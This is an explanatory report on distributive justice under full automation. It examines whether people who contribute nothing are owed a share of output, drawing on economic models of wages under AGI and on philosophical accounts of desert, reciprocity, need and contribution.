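# What is owed to people who produce nothing in a fully automated economy

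## The question and the terms it needs

Distributive justice is the branch of political philosophy about how a society should divide benefits and burdens among its members. Some philosophers favor equal shares, others favor shares based on need or merit, and others accept whatever people end up with through honest trade. Many of these theories, and much everyday talk about fairness, assume that a person's share should depend at least partly on what that person contributes.

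Full automation would put that assumption under strain. The term here means a state in which machines can do every productive task, paid or unpaid, better or more cheaply than people. Suppose it came about. A short argument, the contribution argument, then leads to a conclusion that few people would welcome:

1. A person has a claim to a share of the social product (all the goods and services a society produces in a period) only by contributing to it.
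2. Under full automation almost no one contributes.
3. So almost no one has a claim to a share.

To contribute is to add to what others need or can use, whether or not anyone pays for it, so raising children counts as much as welding. The argument is valid, which means that anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. The conclusion depends mostly on the word "only" in the premise that people earn a share only by contributing. Someone who thinks contributing is one of several good ways to earn a share can grant that machines will do everything and still deny that people would lose their claims.

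The contribution premise has supporters across the political spectrum. An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, states a mild version, that there should be "some proportion between contribution and benefit", and treats this as the foundation of traditional thinking about economic justice. On the left, White, in *Three Questions*, finds a concern for reciprocity behind Marx's anger at exploitation and in the ethical socialists Leonard Hobhouse and R. H. Tawney, who objected to "functionless property", meaning income that goes to people who perform no productive service. Tawney's objection applies to the idle owner of a machine at least as strongly as to the person the machine replaced. *Are Only Contributors Entitled to Social Rights?* (2012) reports that in debates over the welfare state, several opponents of unconditional benefits also start from the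 view that social justice must rest on the idea of society as a productive system of cooperation for mutual benefit.

### A society of 100 people

In an invented society, 100 people once produced 2,000 units of goods a year, or 20 per head. A decent life requires 12 units a year, so the average person produced more than enough for one. Then five of the 100 came to own machines that produce 20,000 units a year. A year of anyone's labour is now worth 1 unit, a twelfth of what a decent life requires. If bare survival also requires more than 1 unit, the other 95 face economic redundancy, which means their labour sells for less than it takes to keep them alive.

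The milder, proportional version of the contribution premise does not help people who produce little or nothing very much. If benefit should match contribution, a person who adds 1 unit has a claim to only 1 unit.

Three ways of dividing the 20,000 units will serve for comparison.

| Division | Each of the 5 owners | Each of the other 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners take all | 4,000 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 200 | 200 |
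| Floor of 12 for everyone, owners keep the rest | 3,772 | 12 |

The floor takes 1,200 units, or 6% of output. In the old economy the same floor would have taken 60%. Too little output is therefore hardly an objection to the floor. Equal shares would require each owner to give up 3,800 units instead of 228, so an argument strong enough to justify the floor may be far too weak to justify equality. For each ground for a claim, the questions are therefore whether it gives the 95 any claim at all and, if so, to how much.

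The question still matters in the 100-person society, despite its wealth, because the society falls short of the abundance in which David Hume thought justice would have no use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* quotes his condition, that every individual "finds himself fully provided" with whatever he could want. Output has risen tenfold, but under the first division 95 people have nothing, and even 200 units each is a limited amount that people could quarrel over.

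On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an outcome is unjust only if some agent, whether a person, a group or an institution, helped bring it about. Someone who sees the market as a neutral arena, where individuals pursue their own purposes, can therefore also set the question aside by calling the 95 unlucky, since nobody need have intended their redundancy, just as nobody intends a drought. But people made the rules of property and tax and can change them by legislation. If the 100 have the power to choose the floor and instead choose "owners take all", or simply let it stand, they have helped bring about the outcome.

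### Standing, shares and charity

The conclusion of the contribution argument is only that the 95 are not owed a share. It does not follow that they are worthless or that anyone may kill them.

A being has basic moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others may not kill, harm or ignore it at will. A claim to a share goes further, because it is a claim of justice on part of the social product. Most of what standing uncontroversially provides is protection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, the main part of the highest moral status is a very strong presumption against interference, which rules out killing a being, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer. Some philosophers add a strong reason to give aid, and fewer explicitly add a strong reason to treat such beings fairly when dividing goods.

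A tourist who spends a week in the 100-person society has full standing. Nobody may rob or kill her, and anyone who finds her bleeding in the road should help. Few people would say that she is therefore due 200 units. Her standing also doesn't depend on her usefulness. Losing one's economic value is a change in social circumstances, and Jeff McMahan, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on here, observes that people ordinarily think the wrongness of killing someone is unaffected by the victim's age, intelligence, temperament or social circumstances.

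The presumption against interference gives people real protection, but it does not secure them food. Five owners could take everything and let their 95 neighbours starve without violating it, as long as they never physically interfered with them. If standing also forbids ignoring people, the owners must count the hunger of the 95 as a reason to help. That still leaves open how strong the reason is, how much help it calls for, and whether anyone may compel the owners to give it.

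Compulsion is part of the difference between justice and charity. Roman law in the sixth century defined justice as the constant will "to render to each his due", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with charity: "we demand justice, but we beg for charity". Someone who withholds what justice requires wrongs a particular person, and generally that person or a third party may compel them to provide it. Gilabert's *Justice and Beneficence* includes both features in its definition of duties of justice. These are duties to preserve or promote people's access to important goods to which they have a right, and enforcing them is justified at first sight, though that justification can fail if enforcement is infeasible or imposes unreasonable burdens.

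A debtor who repays a loan on time, even to a much richer lender, acts justly but not charitably. The reverse case, charity without justice, matters more for the 95. The five owners might give everyone 12 units a year out of kindness, or everyone might have a right to 12 units, which a tax office collects. People would receive the same amount either way and, for the time being, live the same lives. The difference appears when the owners no longer want to give. If the 95 were never owed anything beyond a gift, they can plead, but the owners do them no wrong by stopping. If they had a right to the 12 units, stopping wrongs them, and other people may step in to make the owners pay.

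The line is not perfectly sharp. A parent ought to share presents fairly among the children, yet nobody may force the parent to do so, and in an extreme emergency it may be right to compel more help than justice strictly requires. Some philosophers hold that duties of justice exist only among people who already share an association, such as a system of economic cooperation. Gilabert objects to building that view into the meaning of "justice", because people who believe that outsiders have claims will then restate the same belief in other terms, leaving the disagreement unresolved. The same objection applies to contribution. The contribution premise is a moral thesis that needs an argument, and defining "justice" as fair dealing among contributors would rule out the claim of the 95 without providing one.

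### Desert, entitlement, reciprocity, need and right

People use these five words loosely and sometimes interchangeably, which is a problem here because each can support a different division of the 20,000 units.

*Desert* is being worthy of something because of what one has done or is like, regardless of the rules. A claim of desert involves a person, a thing deserved and a basis for deserving it, as when a student deserves a high grade for excellent work. *Entitlement* is having a right to something under existing rules of property or law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* illustrates the difference with a rich man who leaves his whole fortune to a vicious and already wealthy grandchild and nothing to a poor and devoted one. The vicious grandchild is entitled to the money but does not deserve it, while the devoted one may deserve some of it but is entitled to none. Under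 ordinary property law, the five owners are likewise entitled to all 20,000 units. Whether they deserve them depends on what they did to get the machines, which is deliberately left unspecified in the example. Robert Nozick gave entitlement a much larger role. In his theory, a distribution is just if people acquired what they hold by legitimate steps, going back to a just first acquisition, however the holdings end up distributed.

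*Reciprocity* means giving a fitting return for benefits received. The version that matters most for the 95 is *fair reciprocity*, the principle that those who share in the benefits of cooperation should do their part if they are able.

A *need*, in the sense that carries moral weight, is something a person must have to avoid harm. David Wiggins calls such needs categorical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes them from needs that depend on some further purpose, such as an arsonist's need for a match, which is no reason to give him one. The 12 units in the example roughly represent what people need, though a decent life may well include more than avoiding harm.

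A *right* in the strict sense is a claim-right, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines by another party's duty: one person has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty to that person to do it. An employee's right to wages, for example, corresponds to the employer's duty to pay them. If each of the 95 has a right to 12 units, then somebody has a duty to supply the units, and a theory of that right is incomplete unless it specifies who has that duty. Rights differ from desert, reciprocity and need, which are possible reasons why a person should have a claim. If one of those reasons succeeds, the resulting claim is a right.

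### How the argument can fail

Vallentyne writes in *Distributive Justice* that it is relatively uncontroversial that the "contemporary, productive, rational agents" of our own society have rights of some kind against us, and that beyond this there is much disagreement. Under full automation, nearly everyone would still be contemporary and rational but no longer productive. They would fall outside the uncontroversial group, and the existing disagreements about people outside it would apply to them.

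Every theory of what society owes them has to respond to the contribution argument, and most focus on its contribution premise. Desert theorists ask what counts as contributing and whether a machine's output is really its owner's doing. The mutual-advantage view, which Vallentyne traces to Thomas Hobbes, James Buchanan and David Gauthier, keeps a strict form of the premise, in which people owe justice only to rational agents from whose cooperation they gain. The test becomes whether others do better by dealing with a person, rather than what that person produces, and the 95 may be owed nothing. Fair reciprocity weakens the premise by exempting people who are unable to contribute. Arguments from need and from equal status reject it and hold that a claim can rest on what a person is or lacks. Arguments from common ownership also reject it, on the ground that everyone already owns part of what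 the machines are made from.

The premise that only contributors have a claim faces a problem even without automation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a rule confining justice to participants in cooperation risks excluding seriously disabled people, isolated communities and future generations. Anyone who finds those exclusions intolerable has a reason to doubt that contribution is the only basis for a claim, although they could instead make exceptions for these groups and keep the rule for everyone else. Full automation would make that approach awkward, because the exceptions would cover nearly the whole population.

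The other way out is to argue that many people will still contribute. The City Journal essay considers whether reciprocity still holds "when the economy needs only a few hands" and answers that the economy will go on needing many, in jobs such as massage therapist, personal trainer and physician's assistant. That forecast may be right, but the essay doesn't explain what the 95 would be owed if it is wrong.

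### Why the question is live

Forecasters disagree widely about how close anything like full automation is. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, moved its dates sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expect an AI system in 2027 that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human AI researchers. Less than three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that such a system would arrive before 2029. The largest reason for the change was a report by the evaluation group METR, from which they calculated that AI is already speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

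Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation to take longer. His median date is 2040, according to the introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo published on 27 November. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued in July that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, though the jobs of the future will be radically different.

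Even the forecast with the nearest date is for something less than full automation as defined here, which includes plumbing, nursing and unpaid care as well as office work. Full automation is an assumption in this report, so the arguments do not depend on which dates are right. In present economies, most adults contribute for much of their lives, so a theory can tie claims to contribution and still leave nearly everybody with something. Assuming full automation shows what such a theory would leave them if they had no work to contribute.

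## What it means to contribute nothing

The contribution argument depends on the premise that almost no one contributes under full automation. That premise does not follow from the definition of full automation, which requires only that machines do everything better or more cheaply than people. Someone who works more slowly than a machine still produces something. In the 100-person society, where a year of labour is worth 1 unit, the 95 could add 95 units to the machines' 20,000 if they all worked. This would be less than half a percent of output and far too little for them to live on.

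### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

Economists have a standard argument that people could keep working even if machines were better at everything. A producer has an absolute advantage in a task if it does the task better than others, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less than others by doing it. Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi would give up an hour of very well-paid football for every hour he knitted, so he should still leave the knitting to a slower knitter who is hopeless at football and gives up almost nothing.

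The same reasoning applies to machines as long as there aren't enough of them to do everything at once. In the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith imagines an amount of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour-long appointment, or $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Although the AI doctor produces five times as much value as the human, total value is higher if the computing power is used for engineering and the human sees the patient.

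Comparative advantage gives people work to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on. Suppose a woman makes 10 items an hour, and a machine makes the same 10 in a tenth of an hour. If machine time costs $2 an hour, the machine makes those items for $0.20, so an employer who cares only about cost will pay her at most $0.20 an hour. If food, shelter and other necessities cost her $1 for every hour she works, her wage won't cover them.

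She is then economically redundant. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) defines a strong and a weak form of this condition. In the strong form, machines can do every economically valuable task for less than it costs to keep a human worker alive. In the weak form, the market wage falls below that cost even though some tasks still require people. The paper gives the example of an economy whose machines need someone to press the on-switch every morning. Production would stop without that worker, but an additional worker would add very little, and competition for the job would push the wage below subsistence.

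Korinek and Juelfs argue that the appeal to comparative advantage confuses two questions. Trade economists take a country's workers as given and study where best to employ them, even if they earn very little. They do not usually consider whether those workers produce enough to cover their own upkeep, which is the question redundancy raises.

People also might not always add something to output. The textbook account leaves out the losses that can come from fitting them into production. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch, suggested that a person working among fast and reliable machines might lower the quality of the product or slow its production. The person's marginal product, the amount by which output would fall without them, would then be zero or negative.

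### Scarce computing, land and energy

If someone lived entirely on the items she made, her cost of living would fall along with her wage as machines made those items cheaper. Ten items now sell for about $0.20, so if she earns the full $0.20, she can buy them back. Korinek and Juelfs note that labour becomes redundant only if wages fall faster than the cost of subsistence. The $1 must therefore be spent mostly on things that machines have not made equally cheap.

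The wage ceiling can also rise. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all valuable work with computing power. Computing power keeps growing but is always finite. In the long run the wage for work that both people and machines do settles at

wage = A × c

where c is the computing power needed to reproduce an hour of the person's work and A is the value of what one more unit of computing power would produce. In the example above, c is a tenth of a machine-hour and A is $2. People whose work nobody has bothered to automate earn less than this formula gives, because otherwise it would pay to automate them.

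Restrepo concludes that AGI "does not render labor redundant", but he disagrees with Korinek and Juelfs less than this suggests. He means that labour keeps a positive value because it saves scarce computing power, which is consistent with a wage of $0.20.

If owners of computing power find more valuable uses for it, A rises and the wage rises too. At $15 per machine-hour, the woman's ceiling would be $1.50. Smith expects something like this in the Noahpinion post, because as AI makes a society richer, its members spend more and the best uses of AI become more valuable. Some recent evidence supports him. Patel pointed out in the same interview that an H100, a chip for running AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although the world had much more computing power. But Trammell noted that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, can also be read as the value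 of computation halving every 18 months. Nobody knows which pattern would prevail under full automation.

The machines' demand for land and energy could raise the cost of living. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, describes a future in which AI systems become so numerous that their hardware competes with crops for land, making both land and food expensive. When only humans work, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the resulting labor shortage raises wages. If machines can replace the workers who die, wages can stay below subsistence. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He adds that even then, people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

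The three cases look like this for the woman who makes 10 items an hour:

| Machine-hour | Wage ceiling | Living costs per hour worked | Can she live on her wage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.20 | $1 | No |
| $15 | $1.50 | $1 | Yes, if she earns close to the ceiling |
| $15 | $1.50 | $2 | No |

Smith compares the last case to what happened to horses. Feed got cheaper after the car arrived, but stables took up urban land that people could use more profitably. Because of this danger, he favors some limit on the energy and land that data centres may use.

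Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up with lower wages than they had before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without it and produce there exactly as they used to. If they were worth more inside the zone than outside, moving some of them in would raise total output, and in a competitive economy this would already have happened. This is a serious challenge to the 100-person example. The 95 used to make 20 units each, so it is unclear why any of them would work for 1 unit when they could go on making 20 and trading with one another.

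The 95 probably no longer have the land, fuel and tools. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production also depends on other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and he argues that wages and returns to land together would still rise. That would do little for people who own no land. Whether the 95 are redundant therefore depends on who owns the land as well as on how good the machines are.

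In Restrepo's model, labour's share of total income falls towards zero as computing power grows, even if wages do not fall. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, whereas in an AGI world "we would not be missed".

### The shoe factory

Some philosophers doubt that automation will reduce work at all. In *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, Nieswandt (2020) argues that competitive markets turn better technology into more output rather than fewer jobs or more free time. She points out that the average American worker is about five times as productive as in 1947, yet most employees still report working 40 hours a week or more.

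Nieswandt's example is a factory where 100 workers each stitch a shoe every 12 minutes, which comes to 2,000 pairs in an eight-hour shift. The owner can buy robots that stitch a shoe in 6 minutes but leave the final touches to a worker, who needs another 6. With 100 robots, the owner could halve everyone's hours at full pay and still make 2,000 pairs. Nieswandt calls this Utopia. In Dystopia, the owner buys 50 robots, dismisses half the workers and also makes 2,000 pairs. In More Shoes, the owner buys 100 robots, keeps all the workers on full shifts and makes 4,000 pairs. As long as there are enough buyers, More Shoes is the most profitable, because the owner earns the same profit on each pair as in Dystopia and sells twice as many. Even a workers' cooperative could not choose Utopia for long, since rivals on full shifts would undercut it.

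The result depends on people being needed for the final touches, and under full automation they aren't. The owner still wants to make 4,000 pairs, but can buy a second set of robots to finish them and will hire a person only for less than those robots cost. Nieswandt also assumes that AI will remain limited to narrow, repetitive tasks, so that displaced workers can move into new occupations, as they did when train conductors replaced coachmen. Under full automation, machines can do the new jobs too.

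She considers robots that can do everything, and doubts that a market could survive them. If a few people own all the robots, almost nobody else can pay for shoes. The owners would have to fund a basic income for their former workers to buy the shoes, so they might as well give the shoes away. If the public owns the robots, everyone gets the products free and has no reason to regret losing their jobs.

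Korinek and Juelfs argue that an economy doesn't need wage-earning customers, because people can also spend income from land, capital or government payments. Demand doesn't have to come from people either, since machines could produce only things that other machines use, and the economy would switch from farms to data centers. The owners may therefore not need the 95 as customers any more than as workers.

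### Contribution without a wage

A wage is a narrow measure of contribution. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, define work as activity that meets other people's needs by producing goods or services useful for their reasonable plans of life. Volunteering, housework and care count as work under this definition, but going for a jog doesn't. Raising a child counts because it benefits society as well as the child.

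Under the stricter definition, a contribution must be something society needs, which excludes games and favors among friends. Taking a depressed friend out for golf is useful to him, but society does not depend on it. Building a house for fun contributes nothing necessary if robots would build a better one on request. The looser definition in the contribution argument counts anything others can use, including the golf outing, so nearly everyone would still contribute under full automation. But a condition that anybody with a friend can meet gives little support to the idea that people must earn their share.

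People who produce nothing now may still have contributed through past work. A retired welder adds nothing to this year's output, but the factory she helped build may still be running. People also contributed to AI if companies trained it on their writing. The model could not exist without all of that writing together, although removing one person's old forum posts would hardly change it. Whether these people are part-owners of the machines is a separate question about property. Such contributions come mainly from people who were adults before full automation, and their grandchildren would have nothing similar to point to.

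Althorpe and Finneron-Burns also ask what people would lose if they no longer worked. Philosophers commonly list five goods of work, and they argue that people could find four of them elsewhere:

- income, from something like a basic income paid for by a tax on automation;
- excellence, from sport or another demanding hobby, even if robots play it better;
- community, from friends, clubs and religious groups;
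- meaning, from politics, art, religion or philosophy.

The argument depends on the assumption that people have an income. Someone among the 95 who receives nothing will not be trying to excel at tennis, so we have to settle what people are owed first.

The fifth good, contributing to society, is different because it is part of what makes an activity count as work, so people cannot get it from a hobby if machines do nearly all the work. *A World Without Work* (Susskind, 2026) likewise lists the problem of contribution separately from the problem of distribution. A monthly payment can feed people without giving them a way to contribute.

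Althorpe and Finneron-Burns suspect that this loss would matter less than it seems. Some Marxists value contribution because they think producing for one another is part of human nature. Others value it because they see society as a system of cooperation in which members gain self-respect by doing their part. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue that both views are persuasive because people depend on one another's work. Once that dependence ends, people could define themselves in other ways, and anyone who replies that such a society would no longer be human has to explain why.

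That argument is about what makes a life good and doesn't establish what anyone is owed. Still, if it is right, it weakens one reason for the contribution premise, because a rule that people must contribute makes most sense where everyone depends on everyone else's work, and they no longer would. A defender of the premise could answer that without cooperation there is no joint product to share, which would leave the 95 with even less. So the decline in interdependence helps the 95 only if justice can exist without an exchange of work.

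### Would care remain human work?

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns make one exception to automation, which is affective care, or meeting emotional needs by listening, loving and keeping company. They think robots may take over much of functional care, such as feeding and washing someone, but not affective care, because doing it well involves conscious attention, empathy and respect. The two kinds of care are also hard to separate. For example, a parent who drives a child to baseball practice also talks with the child on the way.

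This combines two claims, the first of which is that machines would get worse results. The paper cites research in which children who spend more time with their parents do better at school and have less contact with the criminal justice system. These are correlations, and they compare more parental time with less, so they tell us little about how a very capable machine would do. Restrepo argues the opposite, imagining an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, never gets tired and knows the patient perfectly. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human instead. If only results matter, it is hard to see why care should stay human forever.

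The other claim is that people need another person to care about them, whatever the results. In *Should We Mourn the Loss of Work?*, a shorter account of their argument, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns write that care lets someone know "they are valued by another person". A machine that was a better therapist would not meet that need. In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind distinguishes two kinds of empathy, recognizing emotions and sharing them. Machines have become good at recognizing emotions, in some cases better than people, but he sees no progress towards machines that share them, and expects none unless machines become conscious. A dying person may want someone who feels her suffering as well as someone who manages it.

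Korinek and Juelfs raise the possibility that a robot priest could pass for a human one, perhaps by making deliberate mistakes. A fooled parishioner might be comforted and stop looking for a human priest. She would still not have the human care she wanted, so demand for it could disappear without machines meeting the need.

Preferences could also change. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, described to Patel an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. When the print was one of 500, the price of the human-made version dropped a lot, while the price of the AI version didn't change. Imas takes this as a sign that buyers want a connection with the artist. The experiment covered only art and current tastes, and he considers it an open question whether people will go on preferring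 human therapists.

The exception for affective care is therefore plausible where a person needs another person's concern, and much weaker for the tasks that surround it. Even so, it would not save most people from redundancy. The 95 could love one another's children and sit with one another's dying parents, and all of that would be contribution, but it would not earn them a living. For that, they would need customers with money. If each of the five owners hired ten companions at 12 units a year, 45 people would still have no customers except those living on the minimum.

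Care would not be shared evenly either. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect women to keep doing most of it, and cite figures showing that stay-at-home fathers whose partners are the only earners do 19 hours of childcare a week, while the mothers do 21. They suggest compulsory care service as a remedy, which raises the question of whether people have a duty to contribute. A strict contribution rule would also have the odd result of rewarding the carers, most of them women, while giving no claim to the infants they care for.

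### Who is non-productive

How many people contribute nothing depends on the definition:

| What "non-productive" means | Who would be non-productive |
|---|---|
| Their labour adds nothing to output | Infants, people too ill to do anything useful, and anyone who would only slow the machines down |
| Their labour adds less, at market prices, than it costs to live | Nearly everyone, including most unpaid carers |
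| They do nothing for others now, paid or unpaid | People who neither care for anyone nor do other useful work |
| They have never contributed | Mainly children, and adults who grew up after full automation and never became carers |

For the contribution argument, a person is non-productive if they meet either of the first two definitions. Only the second definition counts almost everyone as non-productive, because it sets the threshold at a living wage.

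The five owners don't meet that standard either. A year of their labour is also worth 1 unit, and they don't add even that if they leave the machines to run themselves. Unlike the 95, they own the machines, so under a rule that rewards only contributors, they can receive 4,000 units each only if owning a machine counts as contributing.

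## Desert: who would deserve what machines produce

A natural defense of letting the five owners keep 4,000 units each is that they deserve the income because their machines made the goods. People who accept this will tend to think the other 95 deserve almost no income, because they made almost nothing.

Most disputes about desert are about its basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employee who works hard, produces a lot, is loyal to the firm and needs money because of family health problems. People may agree that this employee deserves a raise but disagree about which of those facts is the reason.

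### Contribution, effort and burdens

*Desert or dignity?* (Napoletano 2024) mentions three possible bases for deserving a wage: the value of what a worker contributes, the effort she makes, and the sacrifice the wage compensates. Suppose three people pick apples. A strong picker easily fills ten baskets in a morning, a weak one fills four by working to exhaustion, and a third fills four in an orchard full of wasps. The strong picker deserves the most if desert depends on contribution, the weak one if it depends on effort, and the third if it depends on sacrifice.

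Now suppose machines pick all the apples. An owner who lets them run makes no effort and bears no burden, so she deserves no more than the 95 on the basis of effort or compensation. The 95 could still exert themselves, but a man who carries bricks back and forth all day without benefiting anyone does not seem to deserve an income for it. If effort counts only when it is useful, then desert based on effort depends on contribution. On these two bases, nearly all of the 20,000 units would be deserved by nobody. Contribution looks more promising for the owners, since the machines certainly contribute.

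Napoletano doubts that anyone can deserve a wage. A wage is what an employer gives in exchange for labour, and people don't usually talk about desert in other exchanges. A gardener who pays for seeds is entitled to them, but it would be odd to say that she deserves them. Napoletano also imagines a wealthy worker with several good offers who freely picks a job that pays less than she would deserve. Nothing unjust seems to have happened, although a theory that equates justice with desert implies that it has. A defender of deserved wages could answer that employment is special because people give up so much of their lives to it, but that would not show that shareholders deserve their income.

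### Pay by marginal product

The economist N. Gregory Mankiw gave the contribution view its best-known modern statement. In *Spreading the Wealth Around* (2010) he finds that utilitarianism, the usual framework for designing taxes, clashes with many people's moral intuitions. He explores an alternative, the "Just Deserts Theory", on which a person's compensation should reflect his or her social contribution. With the economics filled in, the case runs as follows:

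1. People deserve income in proportion to what they contribute.
2. What a worker contributes is her marginal product, valued at market prices.
3. In a competitive market, workers earn the value of their marginal product.
4. So in a competitive market, workers earn what they deserve.

Behrle, in *Desert and Economic Interdependence*, says the best argument for measuring contribution by marginal product is that an economy exists to benefit the people in it. A worker's contribution is then the difference her work makes to others, which marginal product roughly measures. Mankiw (2013), in *Defending the One Percent*, imagines a society where supply and demand happen to give everyone the same income. People earn the value of their marginal product, and nobody debates redistribution. On his theory, this equality is a coincidence, and if contributions came to differ, deserved incomes would differ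 too.

Mankiw also compares income to a kidney. Some people defend redistribution as insurance that everyone would have bought before knowing whether they would be rich or poor. In a passage that PBS summarizes, Mankiw argues that the same reasoning would let the government force healthy people to donate kidneys, since everyone would have wanted that insurance too. Hardly anyone would accept forced donation. If people have a right to their organs, he asks, don't they also have a right to the fruits of their labour?

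Critics have attacked several steps of the argument. The essay *Just Deserts?* disputes the economic theory behind the claim that pay follows contribution, and points to differences in bargaining power. *Defending the One Percent?* (2014) separates three claims that Mankiw's argument conflates: that high incomes accompany large contributions, that the contributions cause the incomes, and that they justify them. Someone can accept the first two and reject the third. Noah Smith questioned the third in a 2013 post, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* excerpts. He asked why it is just that a shop clerk on $25,000 a year works for three years to buy a Honda Civic, while a chief executive on $30 million earns the price of one in less than five hours of meetings and emails.

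Full automation adds a difficulty about whose wants count. Behrle notes that market value depends on how much buyers can pay as well as how much they want something. If the 95 have no money, a woman who nurses ten of her neighbours has a marginal product of zero at market prices, while a man who amuses an owner for an afternoon has a positive one, though it is hard to believe that he has done more for others.

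A more basic problem is that Mankiw's theory, applied to labour alone, gives the owners very little, because their labour is worth 1 unit a year. Machines produce the other 3,999 units, and the kidney comparison doesn't obviously cover those. A kidney is part of a person, and labour is at least something a person does, but a robot factory is neither.

### Talents nobody earned

John Rawls rejected the idea that people deserve what their talents earn in the market. Nobody chooses to be born with a surgeon's hands or a gift for mathematics. If a person's contribution depends on such gifts, and the gifts are a matter of luck, the extra income seems to be luck too.

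The usual reply to this objection is that if people could deserve something only on a basis that they also deserved, nobody would ever deserve anything, because everything people do depends partly on things they didn't earn, including the capacity to make an effort. Desert also doesn't always require responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of restaurant patrons who fall ill because the kitchen served spoiled food, and who deserve compensation though they did nothing to cause their illness. Some defenders of contribution, such as David Miller and Thomas Mulligan, partly agree with Rawls. They require that people have fair opportunities to develop their talents, and then let people with unequal talents earn unequal rewards.

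The reply has some force, but it supports the surgeon's claim to desert and not that of the heir to a robot factory. A talent is at least a fact about the person who has it, and she has to use it before anyone benefits. Joel Feinberg, whose work shaped the modern debate, held that people can deserve things only because of facts about themselves. Behrle uses a graded version from Mulligan, the Aboutness Principle, which holds that someone can deserve something on a given basis only to the extent that the basis is about them. How much a machine can make is mostly a fact about the machine, so the heir can deserve little on that basis.

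### Dividing a joint product

Another defect of marginal product is that when people need each other, their marginal products can add up to more than they produce. Suppose an owner and a worker can produce 100 units together but nothing apart. Output falls by 100 if either one leaves, so each has a marginal product of 100. Paying both their marginal product would take 200 units, but they produce only 100.

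In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a measure that avoids this. It supposes that the members of a group arrive one at a time, each adding some amount to output. A person's Shapley value is the average amount they add across every possible order of arrival. The members' values always add up to exactly what the group produces.

With an owner and a worker there are only two orders:

| | Added if the owner arrives first | Added if the worker arrives first | Shapley value |
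|---|---|---|---|
| **They produce 100 only together** | | | |
| Owner | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Worker | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| **The owner's machines produce 100 alone** | | | |
| Owner | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Worker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Behrle quotes a larger example from Mulligan, in which a capitalist has tools and two equally good workers have none. With the tools, one worker makes $10 worth of goods and a second adds $7. The three people can arrive in six possible orders. The capitalist adds nothing in the two where she arrives first, $10 in the two where she arrives second, and $17 in the two where she arrives last. Her average is $9, which leaves $4 for each worker. If the workers were paid their marginal products instead, each would get $7 and the capitalist would keep $3. Both methods measure contribution, but the capitalist's share is three times as large under the first, so "pay people what they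 contribute" doesn't determine what each person should get until a method is chosen.

The bottom half of the table shows a small version of the fully automated case. The worker's value falls from 50 to 0, though she has the same skills and tries just as hard. Only the owner's equipment has changed. If desert must rest on facts about the person who deserves, it is strange that this change could leave her deserving nothing.

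A defender of contribution as the basis for desert could point out that what someone deserves often depends on how other people perform. A sprinter whose time would have won gold last year may finish fourth with the same time this year, and she doesn't deserve the gold. This is a fair point about prizes, because a race is set up to find out who is fastest. But losing a race doesn't deprive the sprinter of food, and whether an economy is that kind of contest is in dispute.

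### What people do only together

Behrle's own objection starts from a Democratic presidential debate in February 2020. Michael Bloomberg said he should have earned his fortune, and Bernie Sanders replied that perhaps Bloomberg's workers had "played some role in that as well". Behrle turns this reply into an argument against large inequalities based on contribution. He grants that some people make a much bigger difference to output than others, but denies that the size of the difference is mainly about them.

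In his central example, 100 workers build a magic house out of mud and thatch. Each brings a little material, and the house could have been built without any single one of them. The house multiplies whatever people put inside by 100. Ninety-nine of the workers bring one bushel of wheat each, and the last, who is a better farmer, brings ten, so the house produces 10,900 bushels. Without the last worker there would be 1,000 fewer, and without any other worker 100 fewer, so rewarding workers by marginal product gives her ten times as much as each of the others.

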